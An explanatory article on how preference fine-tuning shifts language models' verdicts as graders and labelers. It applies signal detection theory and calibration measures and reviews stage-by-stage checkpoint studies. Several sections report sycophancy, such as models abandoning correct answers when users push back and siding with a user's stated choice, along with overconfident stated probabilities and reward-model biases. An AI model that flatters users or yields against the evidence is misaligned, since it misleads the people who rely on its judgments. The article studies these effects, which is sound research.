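# How preference fine-tuning changes a language model's judgments as grader, labeler and source of reward

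## What is being measured when a model's judgment is said to shift?

Preference fine-tuning is a stage in the training of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model first learns to predict how text continues by training on a vast amount of it. Later, its developers train it on pairs of answers to the same request, with one marked as better, and it starts to write more answers like the preferred ones. This is meant to make the model a better assistant, but the same models are now also used to judge text, and training that changes what a model writes can change its judgments too.

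A shift in a model's judgment can mean different things. The model may have become worse at telling good cases from bad ones. It may tell them apart as well as before but need less evidence to say yes. Or it may give the same verdicts with different confidence. Measuring these changes separately is useful because retraining might fix the first but would be a waste of money for the second.

### The jobs and the training

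Models judge text in three kinds of work. A labeler sorts items into categories. In a pilot study in *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), four commercial models labeled short German chat messages as written by a person or by an AI. A judge scores or compares answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) examines judges that mark another model's answers to exam questions, where the share marked right is used to estimate that model's accuracy. In the third kind of work, the model's verdicts serve as the reward in training. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) describes RLAIF, in which an off-the-shelf model compares candidate answers and its choices guide the training of another model. In another variant, the model being trained scores its own answers.

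*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for one family of models, and the team released a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, from each stage. The base model is pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), then trained on selected text in two shorter rounds. Everything after that counts as post-training. It begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers, followed by preference fine-tuning. The last stage is reinforcement learning on checkable answers, in which the model attempts problems, such as mathematics, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The Olmo team also extended this last stage to general chat, where a program often has nothing to check, so the final two stages are less distinct than their names suggest.

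Preference fine-tuning comes in two main forms. In the older form, developers train a separate reward model to predict which answer people would prefer, then use reinforcement learning to push the language model toward answers the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. As Song explains, both methods seek high reward while penalizing the model for drifting too far from a reference model, usually the model before preference fine-tuning.

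Many studies compare a base model with the finished assistant, which has been through supervised fine-tuning, training on preferences and reinforcement learning. A difference between the two models' judgments may therefore have nothing to do with the training on preferences.

### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

Psychologists long ago faced the problem of separating people's ability to judge from their readiness to give a particular answer. In 1949 a president of the Radiological Society of North America pointed out that different radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. Researchers later found that part of the disagreement came from how readily each radiologist called an image positive. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) recount the case in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* and give the standard formulas.

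Signal detection theory starts from two rates. Suppose a judge must decide whether posts break a forum's rules. The hit rate H is the share of rule-breaking posts that the judge labels as violations, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of harmless posts that it labels as violations. The theory assumes that each post produces some amount of evidence of a violation, that rule-breaking posts produce more on average, and that the amounts for the two groups form overlapping bell curves. The judge labels a post as a violation when the evidence exceeds a cut-off, called the criterion. Lowering the criterion raises both rates. H can rise while F falls only if the curves move farther apart.

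Two formulas recover the distance between the curves and the position of the cut-off:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.933) is about 1.5 and z(0.309) is about −0.5. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations; at zero the judge cannot tell the cases apart at all. The criterion, c, is the distance of the cut-off from the point midway between the peaks. A negative c means a lean toward yes and a positive c a lean toward no. (Some authors drop the minus sign in the second formula, which reverses the reading, so it is worth checking.)

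Two hypothetical judges, A and B, label the same 1,000 posts. Both have a d′ of 2, but A has a c of −0.5 and B has a c of +0.5.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.933 | 0.691 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.309 | 0.067 |
| **500 violations, 500 harmless posts** | | |
| Posts labeled as violations | 621 | 379 |
| Correct labels | 813 | 813 |
| **200 violations, 800 harmless posts** | | |
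| Posts labeled as violations | 434 | 191 |
| Correct labels | 740 | 885 |

With an even mix, the judges have identical accuracy, but A reports 242 more violations than B, so they would give very different estimates of how much abuse the forum has. When violations are rarer, B is correct 88.5% of the time and A 74%, though B is no better at telling violations from harmless posts. B scores higher because it leans toward calling posts harmless, which is usually right. B's total of 191 reported violations is close to the true 200 only because the 53 harmless posts it wrongly flagged nearly offset the 62 violations it missed. The right setting for c is not always zero, because it depends on how common violations are and how harmful each kind of error is.

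Researchers need both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, calls it a common mistake to test items from only one category and report the share correct. A person who answers "yes, I saw that face" to every face will score 100% on faces from the study list, even with no memory of them. Laubrock's pilot could be misread in the same way. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had written the AI messages themselves. Across five prompts, GPT-5.4 labeled at most 7% of its own messages as AI, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%. These hit rates are very low, but we can't tell from them alone whether the models could distinguish the AI messages from the others.

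The models' confidence ratings let a researcher measure how well a model orders the messages without fixing a cut-off. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen positive item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is chance level. For Claude Opus 4.6 the AUC ranged from 0.69 to 0.90, depending on the prompt, so its ratings were informative but its cut-off for answering "AI" was far too strict. For the smaller GPT-5.4-mini the AUC ranged from 0.20 to 0.34, which is worse than chance. Laubrock points out that a bias toward answering "human" cannot cause this, since it moves the cut-off equally for all messages. The evidence behind the ratings must have pointed in the wrong direction.

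The meaning of a given c depends on sensitivity. A c of half a standard deviation is a quarter of the distance between the peaks when d′ is 2, but half of it when d′ is 1. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when language models act, ranked models by its own measure of threshold and found that this ranking agreed more closely with the ranking by c divided by d′ (0.99) than with the ranking by c alone (0.77). Another problem is that a judge with a very strong lean may have a hit rate or false-alarm rate of exactly 0 or 1, for which z is infinite. The most common remedy, according to Stanislaw and Todorov, replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of items used to compute the rate. An alternative that may work better adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to the number of items of each kind before computing the rates.

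### Confidence is a separate matter

A judge can attach a probability to its verdict, and calibration is how closely such probabilities match how often the verdicts are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hundred predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which eighty should be correct. Formally, for every p from 0 to 1, the proportion correct among all predictions made with confidence p should equal p.

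The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the n predictions into M bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy within each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

|Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m. An ECE of 0 is perfect.

A judge can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still label badly. Suppose a model gives 500 posts a 10% probability of breaking the rules and another 500 a 70% probability, and that 50 posts in the first group and 350 in the second do break them. The probabilities are perfectly calibrated. But if the forum's operator removes only posts above 80%, the system removes nothing and misses all 400 violations. A cut-off at 50% would have caught 350 of them. Conversely, a judge that labels all 1,000 posts correctly but reports a confidence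 of 0.6 each time has an ECE of 0.4.

A model's stated confidence can be inaccurate as a probability and still be useful for ranking its answers. In a pilot for *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), GPT-6 Luna had to pick the correct legal holding from a list or abstain if none was correct. When there was no correct option, it still picked one 60% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 0.91. On the same items, two specialized decision models had expected calibration errors of only 0.07 and 0.08, while GPT-6 Luna's was 0.29. Even so, treating every answer with a stated confidence below 0.90 as an abstention reduced wrong picks to about the same level as a veto by a decision model. Choosing that threshold, however, requires a set of items with known answers.

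### Three models as signal detectors

Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, applied the full signal detection analysis to three small models, after publicly registering the hypotheses before collecting any data. The models were the base and instruction-tuned (that is, post-trained) versions of Llama-3-8B and an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B. Each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 trials. The software divides a model's raw scores for the possible next tokens by the temperature before converting them to probabilities. Raising the temperature spreads out probability that would otherwise be concentrated on the highest-scoring token.

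The study's two kinds of case were correct and incorrect answers, and its evidence was the average log-probability per token that the model assigned to its own answer. A liberal criterion therefore means a readiness to be confident rather than to say yes.

Cacioli found that raising the temperature changed both c and the AUC, although the main hypothesis was that it would change only c. That hypothesis was based on an analogy with payoffs. A listener who is paid more for every tone detected reports more tones, real and imagined, with no change in hearing. Temperature likewise leaves the raw scores unchanged, so it was expected to leave the AUC unchanged too. Between the lowest and highest temperatures, however, the AUC rose by between 0.071 and 0.146, above the study's limit of 0.016 for "no change", and c went from about −2.88 to about −1.40.

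This was not a gain in knowledge, because the base Llama's accuracy on TriviaQA, the larger of the two question sets, fell from 59.2% to 33.6%. The analogy fails because changing the payoff leaves the listener's tone the same, while changing the temperature changes the answer that the model generates, which is the item being judged. The temperature change also spreads the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers further apart. Comparisons of a judge before and after training should hold the temperature fixed, because a change in temperature alone may produce a difference in "sensitivity".

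Cacioli also tried to show what ECE misses. The planned test required models whose ECE values were within 0.03 of each other, but the values spanned 0.27, so Cacioli instead examined the weaker question of whether ECE and the signal-detection measures carry different information. On TriviaQA at a temperature of 1, the tuned Llama had an ECE of 0.089 and Mistral had 0.112, so Llama looks slightly better. But Mistral scored higher on d_a, a relative of d′ that allows the two bell curves to differ in width, by 1.97 to 1.39, and had a more liberal criterion. Cacioli concludes that Mistral needs a different threshold, not more capability.

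That pair is an unreliable example because Mistral has the lower AUC in the same runs, 0.713 against 0.773, and Cacioli warns that Mistral's d_a depends heavily on how the data are binned, with 1.45 to 1.59 as the more trustworthy range. The general point holds without it. A judge that reports 70% confidence on every item and is right on 70% of them has a perfect ECE, but its confidence ratings cannot separate right verdicts from wrong ones.

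The result most relevant to post-training is also uncertain. At a temperature of 1, the base and tuned Llamas had nearly the same d_a, 1.45 and 1.39, but clearly different criteria, −1.92 and −2.40. Cacioli takes this as a sign that instruction tuning mainly changes how a model responds, not its ability to discriminate. But the base model discriminated better by AUC, 0.836 to 0.773, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. At a temperature of 0.1, the tuned model had a considerably higher d_a than the base model, 1.43 to 1.03. The evidence variable is also a problem, because the models often gave their own wrong answers a higher log-probability than correct answers in someone else's wording. The comparison covers only one pair of 8-billion-parameter models, so it cannot settle whether tuning moves only the threshold.

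A sturdier finding is that the two curves differ in width. The formula for d′ assumes equal widths, but in all 42 of Cacioli's conditions the evidence for correct answers was more spread out. The estimated ratio of the narrower width to the wider went as low as 0.52 in the tuned models. Suppose the ratio is 0.6 and the peaks are two standard deviations apart, measured on the narrower curve. With the cut-off half a standard deviation above the lower peak, the formula gives a d′ of 1.4. Moving only the cut-off, up by one standard deviation, raises d′ to 1.8. A change in the cut-off would then look like an improvement in ability, which is a good reason to report the AUC as well.

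### Error that leans and error that scatters

Directional bias is error that leans one way, while noise falls on either side and averages out. If a grader's scores are off by about one point at random, the error in the average score shrinks to about a tenth of a point over 100 answers and about a hundredth over 10,000. If a grader instead adds half a point to every score, the average stays half a point too high however many answers it grades.

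Panels of judges work on the same principle. Song describes methods that pool the verdicts of several models to average out the noise in each. Pooling reduces a bias only to the extent that the judges are biased in different directions, and several biases are common among models: toward longer answers, toward the first answer, and toward the output of their own model family. Judging each pair twice, with the order swapped, cancels the bias toward the first answer but not the bias toward longer ones. A judge that favors longer answers in effect has one threshold for long answers and another for short ones, which a single value of c for all answers would not reveal. Audits of labelers in use therefore have to measure the direction of errors as well as their number.

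Ordinary error bars don't reveal a judge's bias, because they reflect only scatter. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, one judge estimated the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 on mathematics questions at 0.822, with an interval from 0.798 to 0.845, when the true accuracy was 0.735. More questions would have narrowed the interval around the wrong number. The same judge overrated Gemma 3 by less, estimating 0.776 when the true accuracy was 0.738. The two models were practically tied, with Gemma ahead by 0.003, but the judge's verdicts put Qwen ahead by 0.046, with an interval that excluded a tie.

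## Why would training on preferences move a model's verdicts?

In theory, reinforcement learning on a reward model and DPO lead to the same trained model, which can be described by an exact formula. For a judge that answers yes or no, the formula gives the change in its answers based on how much more reward one answer earns than the other and how heavily training penalizes change.

### From reward to log-odds

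Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, π_ref for the reference model and r(x,y) for the reward. Training looks for the π that maximizes

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over the new model's answers. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they diverge. The number β determines how strongly training penalizes divergence.

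At the optimum, r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] has the same value for every answer to a given prompt. If one answer had a higher value than another, moving a little probability to it would raise the total. Solving for π gives

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived DPO by solving this known result for the reward.

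For a grading prompt, divide the formula for "yes" by the formula for "no". Z(x) cancels, and taking logarithms leaves

log[π*(yes)/π*(no)] = log[π_ref(yes)/π_ref(no)] + [r(yes) − r(no)]/β

The left side is the log-odds of a yes after training. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) proves the same relation for any two answers.

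Suppose β is 0.1 and "yes" earns 0.1 more reward than "no". The log-odds of "yes" rise by 1, so a judge that gave "yes" a probability of 0.50 now gives it about 0.73. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the same reward difference makes "yes" 2.6 × 10⁴³ times as likely as "no" for the same judge.

A reward difference of 0.1 corresponds to a very slight preference among raters. Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers one answer is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is its reward minus the other's. Comparisons reveal only such differences (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), so the absolute level of a reward has no meaning. With d = 0.1, raters choose "yes" 52.5% of the time. At β = 0.1, that slight preference is enough to take the judge from 50% to 73%.

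Many judges write out their reasoning before the verdict, so many different answers can end in "yes". Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze the equivalent case in which replies agree or disagree with a user. When their result is applied to verdicts, the log-odds of "yes" change by the logarithm of a ratio: the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's yes-answers, divided by the same average over its no-answers. Because the exponential gives so much weight to high rewards, a few unusually well-rewarded arguments for "yes" can raise the odds of "yes" even when yes-answers have a lower average reward than no-answers.

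### Three kinds of shift

What happens to a judge's verdicts depends on how the reward difference varies from item to item.

If "yes" gets the same bonus on every item, its log-odds rise by the same amount on every item. The items stay in the same order, so the AUC does not change and only the criterion moves. Suppose a judge has a d′ of 2 and no bias toward either answer, its log-odds correctly reflect the evidence, and it always gives the more probable answer. Adding 1 to its log-odds of "yes" lowers its criterion by 1/d′, or half a standard deviation. Its hit rate rises from 0.841 to 0.933 and its false-alarm rate from 0.159 to 0.309, which are the rates of Judge A in the forum example.

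The bonus may instead grow with the evidence, favoring "yes" where the judge already leans toward yes and "no" where it leans toward no. Training then multiplies the log-odds, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. Verdicts at a cut-off of 0.5 stay the same, but the probabilities become more extreme, and a calibrated judge becomes overconfident. This can happen even with unbiased raters. If the reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and a calibrated judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.60, answering "yes" has an expected reward 0.2 higher than answering "no". At β = 0.1, training raises the probability of "yes" from 0.60 to 0.92.

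| Probability of "yes" before training | After a bonus of 0.1 on every item | After a bonus of 0.1 × the item's log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

(Both columns assume β = 0.1.)

A bonus tied to an irrelevant feature is more damaging. Suppose "yes" earns the extra 0.1 only when the answer being judged is long. A long answer that the judge used to pass with probability 0.45 now passes with probability 0.69 and ranks above a short answer at 0.65. Unless long answers are better, the judge has become worse at ranking answers overall, though the order among long answers and among short ones is unchanged.

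Reward models can pick up such features from slight patterns in their data. To check for this, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) counts how often a feature appears in the chosen and the rejected replies in 2,500 training examples, then compares how strongly the feature correlates with people's choices and with the reward model's. A much stronger correlation for the reward model suggests that it has exaggerated the pattern in the raters' choices.

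Real models can show several of these changes at once. Laubrock told models what share of the texts came from an AI. An ideal observer would respond by adding the same amount to every text's log-odds. Base models did add a uniform amount, but it was only 6–51% of the ideal. After post-training, the amount exceeded the ideal in five of six model families and varied from text to text. The post-trained models' log-odds were also more extreme overall.

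### From chat replies to verdicts

This argument has a large gap. The formula applies to prompts for which training supplies a reward, and few of those ask for a verdict. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) sorted the prompts in open DPO datasets by task. In the four general datasets, requests for information made up 37–51% of prompts, with mathematics usually next. The other types they name include coding, creative writing, editing and role play, but not grading. Some pairs probably compare verdicts, because UltraFeedback, one of the four, takes some of its prompts from FLAN, a collection of older language tasks that includes classification. But in most pairs, raters chose between two chat replies rather than between grades such as "yes" and "no".

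In some preference datasets, nobody ranked the replies. Ettinger and colleagues built the preference pairs for Olmo 3's reasoning model by taking the chosen reply from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion. Training on such pairs favors whatever distinguishes the larger model's replies from the smaller one's, which could include habits that no developer intended to teach.

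Any change in a judge's log-odds, whatever caused it, equals some reward difference divided by β, so one can always calculate an implied reward for "yes" afterwards. The formula therefore describes the shift without explaining it. Explaining it requires knowing what the model learned from chat replies and why that would carry over to grading.

We know that preference training can affect behavior that the preference pairs don't directly teach. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, argue that models trained to strongly favor the preferred reply in a pair also strongly favor one option in multiple-choice questions, whether or not it is correct. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a tendency to agree with users can spread through preference pairs with neutral content.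 Preference training could change a model's grading in at least four ways, which would lead to different errors.

**Agreement with the user.** If raters prefer replies that agree with them, the model may learn to agree in general. As a grader, it would be lenient when the user hints that the work is good ("I'm quite proud of this proof") and harsh when the user hints at a mistake. Its verdicts on neutral requests would change little, unless the model has come to treat "yes" as the agreeable answer.

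People's preference for agreement is weaker than is often assumed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a model score how much the replies in three sets of human comparisons agreed with the user. In HH-RLHF, a dataset by Anthropic, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries. Much of the preference was for agreeing with users who were right. But when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, while in Community Alignment the less agreeable reply was preferred more often, by 2.3 points.

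Even a modest preference can have a considerable effect after training. In Community Alignment, the figures behind the 1.5-point gap are 15.8% and 14.3%, so among pairs that differed in agreeableness, raters chose the more agreeable reply 52.5% of the time. The same rate moved the judge from 50% to 73% above. The comparison is rough because the replies also differed in other ways and the gap varies with the kind of claim.

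Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and had public reward models score 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user. Corrections earned more on average for most questions, but agreement earned more for about 30–40% of them. They then generated several replies per question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies produced more agreement on questions where the reward favored agreement, and less on the others. A grader that learned from such rewards would not lean the same way on every question.

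A general habit of saying yes is also hard to find in finished models. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, 18 of 21 models answered "yes" less often than the rule they had been given warranted. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) asked about the same proposition in two wordings that reverse the meaning of "yes", and found a preference for "no" in every combination of model and language under the plain question. The preference averaged 0.11, which amounts to a 22-point difference between the two wordings. Neither result shows the effect of preference fine-tuning, since these models might have favored "no" even more strongly without it.

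**Avoidance of harm.** Raters who reward caution about dangerous or offensive content might produce a labeler that needs less evidence to call a post hateful. It would catch more real violations and flag more harmless posts, but its grading of algebra should not change. *BiasGuard* (Fan, Chen and Liu, 2025) reports false alarms of this kind from models asked whether texts were socially biased. On the SBIC dataset, GPT-4o was 58% accurate, and its rate of wrong "biased" verdicts was 40.4%. On another dataset, Implicit Toxicity, that rate was only 5%, and most of its errors were failures to spot toxic text. Giving GPT-4o written criteria reduced the rate on SBIC to 5.6%. A fixed aversion to harm does not easily explain error rates that vary so much with the texts and the instructions. The study also had no version of GPT-4o without preference fine-tuning for comparison.

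**Confident tone.** Some reward models' scores suggest that confident replies win comparisons. If so, a grader trained on preferences might state higher probabilities and hedge its verdicts less, without favoring either side. Training could also make its tone less confident. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared models before and after fine-tuning on preferences and rated their style on scales from 1 to 10. Fine-tuning raised sycophancy by 0.50 and specificity by 0.46 but lowered opinionatedness by 0.11. A grader that became less opinionated might give more scores near the middle of its scale.

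People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to read. *Verbalized Sampling* models this by adding α × log π_ref(y|x) to the reward, so likelier text gets a higher reward. The optimal policy then raises π_ref to the power 1 + α/β, which for a yes/no verdict multiplies the reference model's log-odds by the same number. Without this added term, equally rewarded answers keep their relative probabilities, as GX-Chen and colleagues show. In 6,874 pairs of replies that raters had judged equally correct, the estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Taken literally, an α of 0.57 and a β of 0.1 would turn a probability of 0.60 into 0.94. Nobody knows whether an estimate from full chat replies holds for a one-word verdict. If it does, a grader that samples its answers would give its most common verdict more often, and its scores on a ten-point scale would bunch around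 the values the reference model already favored.

### Two objections

Real training stops well before the perfect optimization the formula describes, so no developer expects one answer to become 10⁴³ times as likely as another. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited comparison data and exact optimization, neither of which exists. The data are also noisy. Djuhera and colleagues found that a separate reward model disagreed with the recorded preference in 20–30% of pairs in the general DPO datasets. The predicted size of a shift is therefore unreliable. Its direction is more credible, because in the test the reward gap predicted whether agreement would rise or fall. But even the direction can reverse under strong optimization if a few replies have extreme rewards.

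The other objection is that a judge's verdicts can move without any reward. In SFT, as Liu and colleagues note, the model learns the style and format of the example answers as well as their content. Suppose the examples include yes/no questions and 70% of the answers are "yes". A model with an even prior could learn a 70% prior for "yes", which would add log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, to its log-odds of "yes" on every question. That is nearly as much as the reward bonus in the worked example. Since the SFT model usually serves as π_ref in the next stage, the two shifts add up. A judge that began with a 0.50 probability of "yes" would reach 0.70 after SFT and 0.86 after preference fine-tuning. Anyone who compared only the base model with the finished assistant would see a single jump of 36 percentage points.

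## At which stage of training does the shift appear, and what decides its direction?

To measure how much each stage of training contributes to a jump like that, researchers need the intermediate models, but most developers release only the final one. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, has published checkpoints of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 (which starts from Meta's Llama 3.1) after SFT, after DPO and after the final reinforcement learning. Anyone can ask each checkpoint the same questions and compare its results with the previous checkpoint's to find the change from each stage.

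The subtraction doesn't show which part of the stage caused the shift. The DPO stage combines an algorithm, preference pairs and settings, and it starts from the model that SFT produced. Each stage also has only one official run, which the developers selected. Ettinger and colleagues tried several learning rates and dataset sizes at the DPO stage for their reasoning models, then picked a checkpoint based on its benchmark scores and some informal tests. Another run with equally good scores might have had somewhat different biases.

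### Four shifts, stage by stage

In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) set a random share of a model's internal activations to zero (dropout) or added random noise to them while the model read a sentence, then asked it whether this had happened. The task has hits and false alarms like any labeling task, although the evidence is unusual because it comes from the model's own activations.

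Olmo 3.1 32B rarely answered "yes", even though it could usually tell which of two sentences had been altered. The base model had answered at chance. After SFT, "yes" became more frequent as the interference grew stronger. DPO then made "yes" less frequent for both kinds of interference, and the final stage reduced its frequency slightly further.

To check whether the model had learned to deny anything odd about its own processing, the team also asked about things it could not know, such as whether a coin flipped earlier had landed on heads. DPO made "no" more frequent on these questions too, and by a larger amount than on questions about the model's processing. It changed nothing when the correct answer was plainly "yes", as when the model had to say whether an English sentence was in English. Fornasiere and colleagues conclude that DPO raised the model's threshold for answering "yes" (its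 criterion) without reducing its ability to tell when "yes" was correct (its sensitivity).

There is good evidence for a higher criterion, because a drop in "yes" answers to a question with no correct answer can only reflect a change in bias. It is less certain that sensitivity stayed the same, because the study plots how often the model said "yes" but gives no d′. Accuracy at choosing between two sentences exceeded 95% after every post-training stage, but a loss of sensitivity would be hard to see in scores that high. There is also a hint of such a loss, since the highest dropout rate at which the model was still guessing between the two sentences rose from 0.06 after SFT to 0.26 after DPO. Either the model had become less sensitive to weak dropout, or a stronger habit of picking one letter masked what it could detect. The corresponding value for noise did not change.

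A judge's lean can also depend on what the user seems to want. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, used 20 everyday decisions with two defensible options each, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. In one version the user asks whether Luna is the better choice, and in another the user first says, "I've settled on Luna." The effect of the stated choice is the difference in how often the model says "yes" in the two versions. Parikh tested both options of every decision, so any general tendency to say "yes" or to favor one of the options cancels out.

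| Effect of a stated choice, in percentage points | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | +19 | +19 | +42 | +36 |
| Olmo 3 7B | −1 | +13 | +18 | +18 |
| Tülu 3 8B | +2 | +20 | +24 | +24 |

On the same measure, the increase appears at different stages in different models. In the 32B model, the whole increase came at DPO, and the 95% intervals, 10 to 28 points after SFT and 28 to 56 after DPO, only just touch. In the two smaller models, most of the increase came at SFT.

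Part of the jump to +42 may come from lower agreement on the neutral question. The share of the 32B model's replies that were a yes or a no fell from 98% after SFT to 85% after DPO, and Parikh counts all other replies as not agreeing. If the model hedged mainly when the user had stated no choice, that alone would widen the gap. The same model's drift toward "No" would also widen it if the drift was weaker when the user had stated a choice.

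When the user gave a milder cue by ending the sentence with "right?", the effect rose at the DPO stage from 8 to 16 points in Olmo 3.1 32B and fell from 12 to 2 in Tülu 3. The intervals overlap in both cases, so neither change is certain.

Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, tested whether a model's prediction of a coin flip leans toward the harmless outcome. A user's message describes a harmless task and a harmful one, says that a coin flip will decide between them, and stops just before the result. The model should give "heads" and "tails" equal probability as the next word. Nguyen subtracted the probability of the result that leads to the harmful task from that of the result that leads to the harmless one, then averaged the difference over 400 items, balanced for task order and coin side.

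In Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, the ordinary chat version, the score was about +0.10 in the base model and barely changed at SFT. It rose to +0.40 at DPO and stayed there. This means the probability of the harmless result rose from 55% to 70%. In Olmo 3 32B Think, which reasons at length before answering, the score stayed near the base value at every stage.

A training stage can change a model internally while barely changing its output, so similar output at two checkpoints doesn't prove that training had no effect. Nguyen also applied the model's final output step to its earlier layers (the logit lens). In the base model, the bias reached +0.31 late in the network, and the last layers mostly cancelled it. SFT removed the bias from the middle layers, although the output barely changed. DPO brought it back at about twice the strength, and this time much of it reached the output.

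The remaining study, *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein, 2026), compared the shift with the preference data. It gave models a text and a question about it, and in two of three datasets the text contradicted well-known facts. It then measured how well a feature of the text, such as its word overlap with the question, predicted whether the model's answer would follow the text. The measure is AUC, where 0.5 means the feature predicts no better than chance.

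SFT shifted all four models toward texts that were short, fluent and similar to the question. The effect of DPO differed between models. It returned Llama 3.2 1B's sensitivities roughly to their pre-SFT levels, but strengthened the preference for word overlap in the Tülu 3 version of Llama 3.1 8B. The two models had trained on different preference pairs. Wangsajaya and colleagues compared the preferred and rejected answers in each set and found that the sign of the difference broadly matched whether the AUC ended up above or below 0.5.

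Sensitivity to word overlap rose in one model and fell in the other, although preferred answers had more overlap than rejected ones in both preference datasets. The difference was 0.031 in the 8B model's dataset and 0.008 in the 1B model's. The size of this difference might explain the opposite shifts, but its sign can't. The models also differ in scale, which is another possible explanation.

### What the Instruct and Think pairs contain

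Nguyen attributes the contrast between Instruct and Think to their preference data. In Nguyen's account, the Instruct pairs rank ways of behaving as an assistant, while the Think pairs rank the quality of reasoning, so the model learns a preference for harmlessness only from the Instruct pairs.

The prompts don't fit that description very well, because mathematics, coding and science make up only about a third of the 200,000 Think prompts in Ettinger and colleagues' list of sources. More than 40,000 come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and about 11,900 come from safety datasets. The team chose this mixture through experiments for the Instruct model and then reused it for Think.

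The answers differ more. In every Think pair, the preferred answer comes from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, both with the reasoning written out. The Instruct data for the 7B model contain 125,000 pairs from the same two models, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They also contain 125,000 pairs in which GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 models that did not reason first, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations.

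So the harmlessness bias could come from the judged pairs, or from the contrast between short answers, which long reasoning dilutes. It could also depend on the earlier SFT stage, which differed between the two pipelines. The test may also suit the Think model badly, since it reads off a coin result from a model trained to reason first. The comparison does show that a DPO stage is not enough by itself to create the bias.

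### Same model, same algorithm, different pairs

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports a cleaner test on Olmo 3 7B, which holds the starting model, the prompts and the algorithm fixed and changes only the preference pairs. The model first answers a multiple-choice question correctly, and then the user pushes back, for example with "That's wrong! Try again." The test measures how often the model abandons its correct answer, averaged over 1,000 questions and 11 forms of pushback.

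| Training after the SFT checkpoint | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| DPO on the full Instruct data | 31.6% |
| DPO, Qwen3 32B preferred to Qwen3 0.6B | 38.1% |
| DPO, the same pairs with the labels swapped | 0.6% |
| DPO on the pairs judged by GPT-4.1 | 21.1% |
| Imitation of the preferred answers only | 21.3% |
| Six other methods that contrast the two answers | 32–45% |

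Swapping the labels reversed the direction of the change, but the model trained on swapped labels was also worse in general. It answered 39.3% of the full question set correctly, against 57.7% for the model trained on the original labels, partly because a fifth of its replies contained no readable choice. It still gave in 82% of the time when the user named a particular wrong option.

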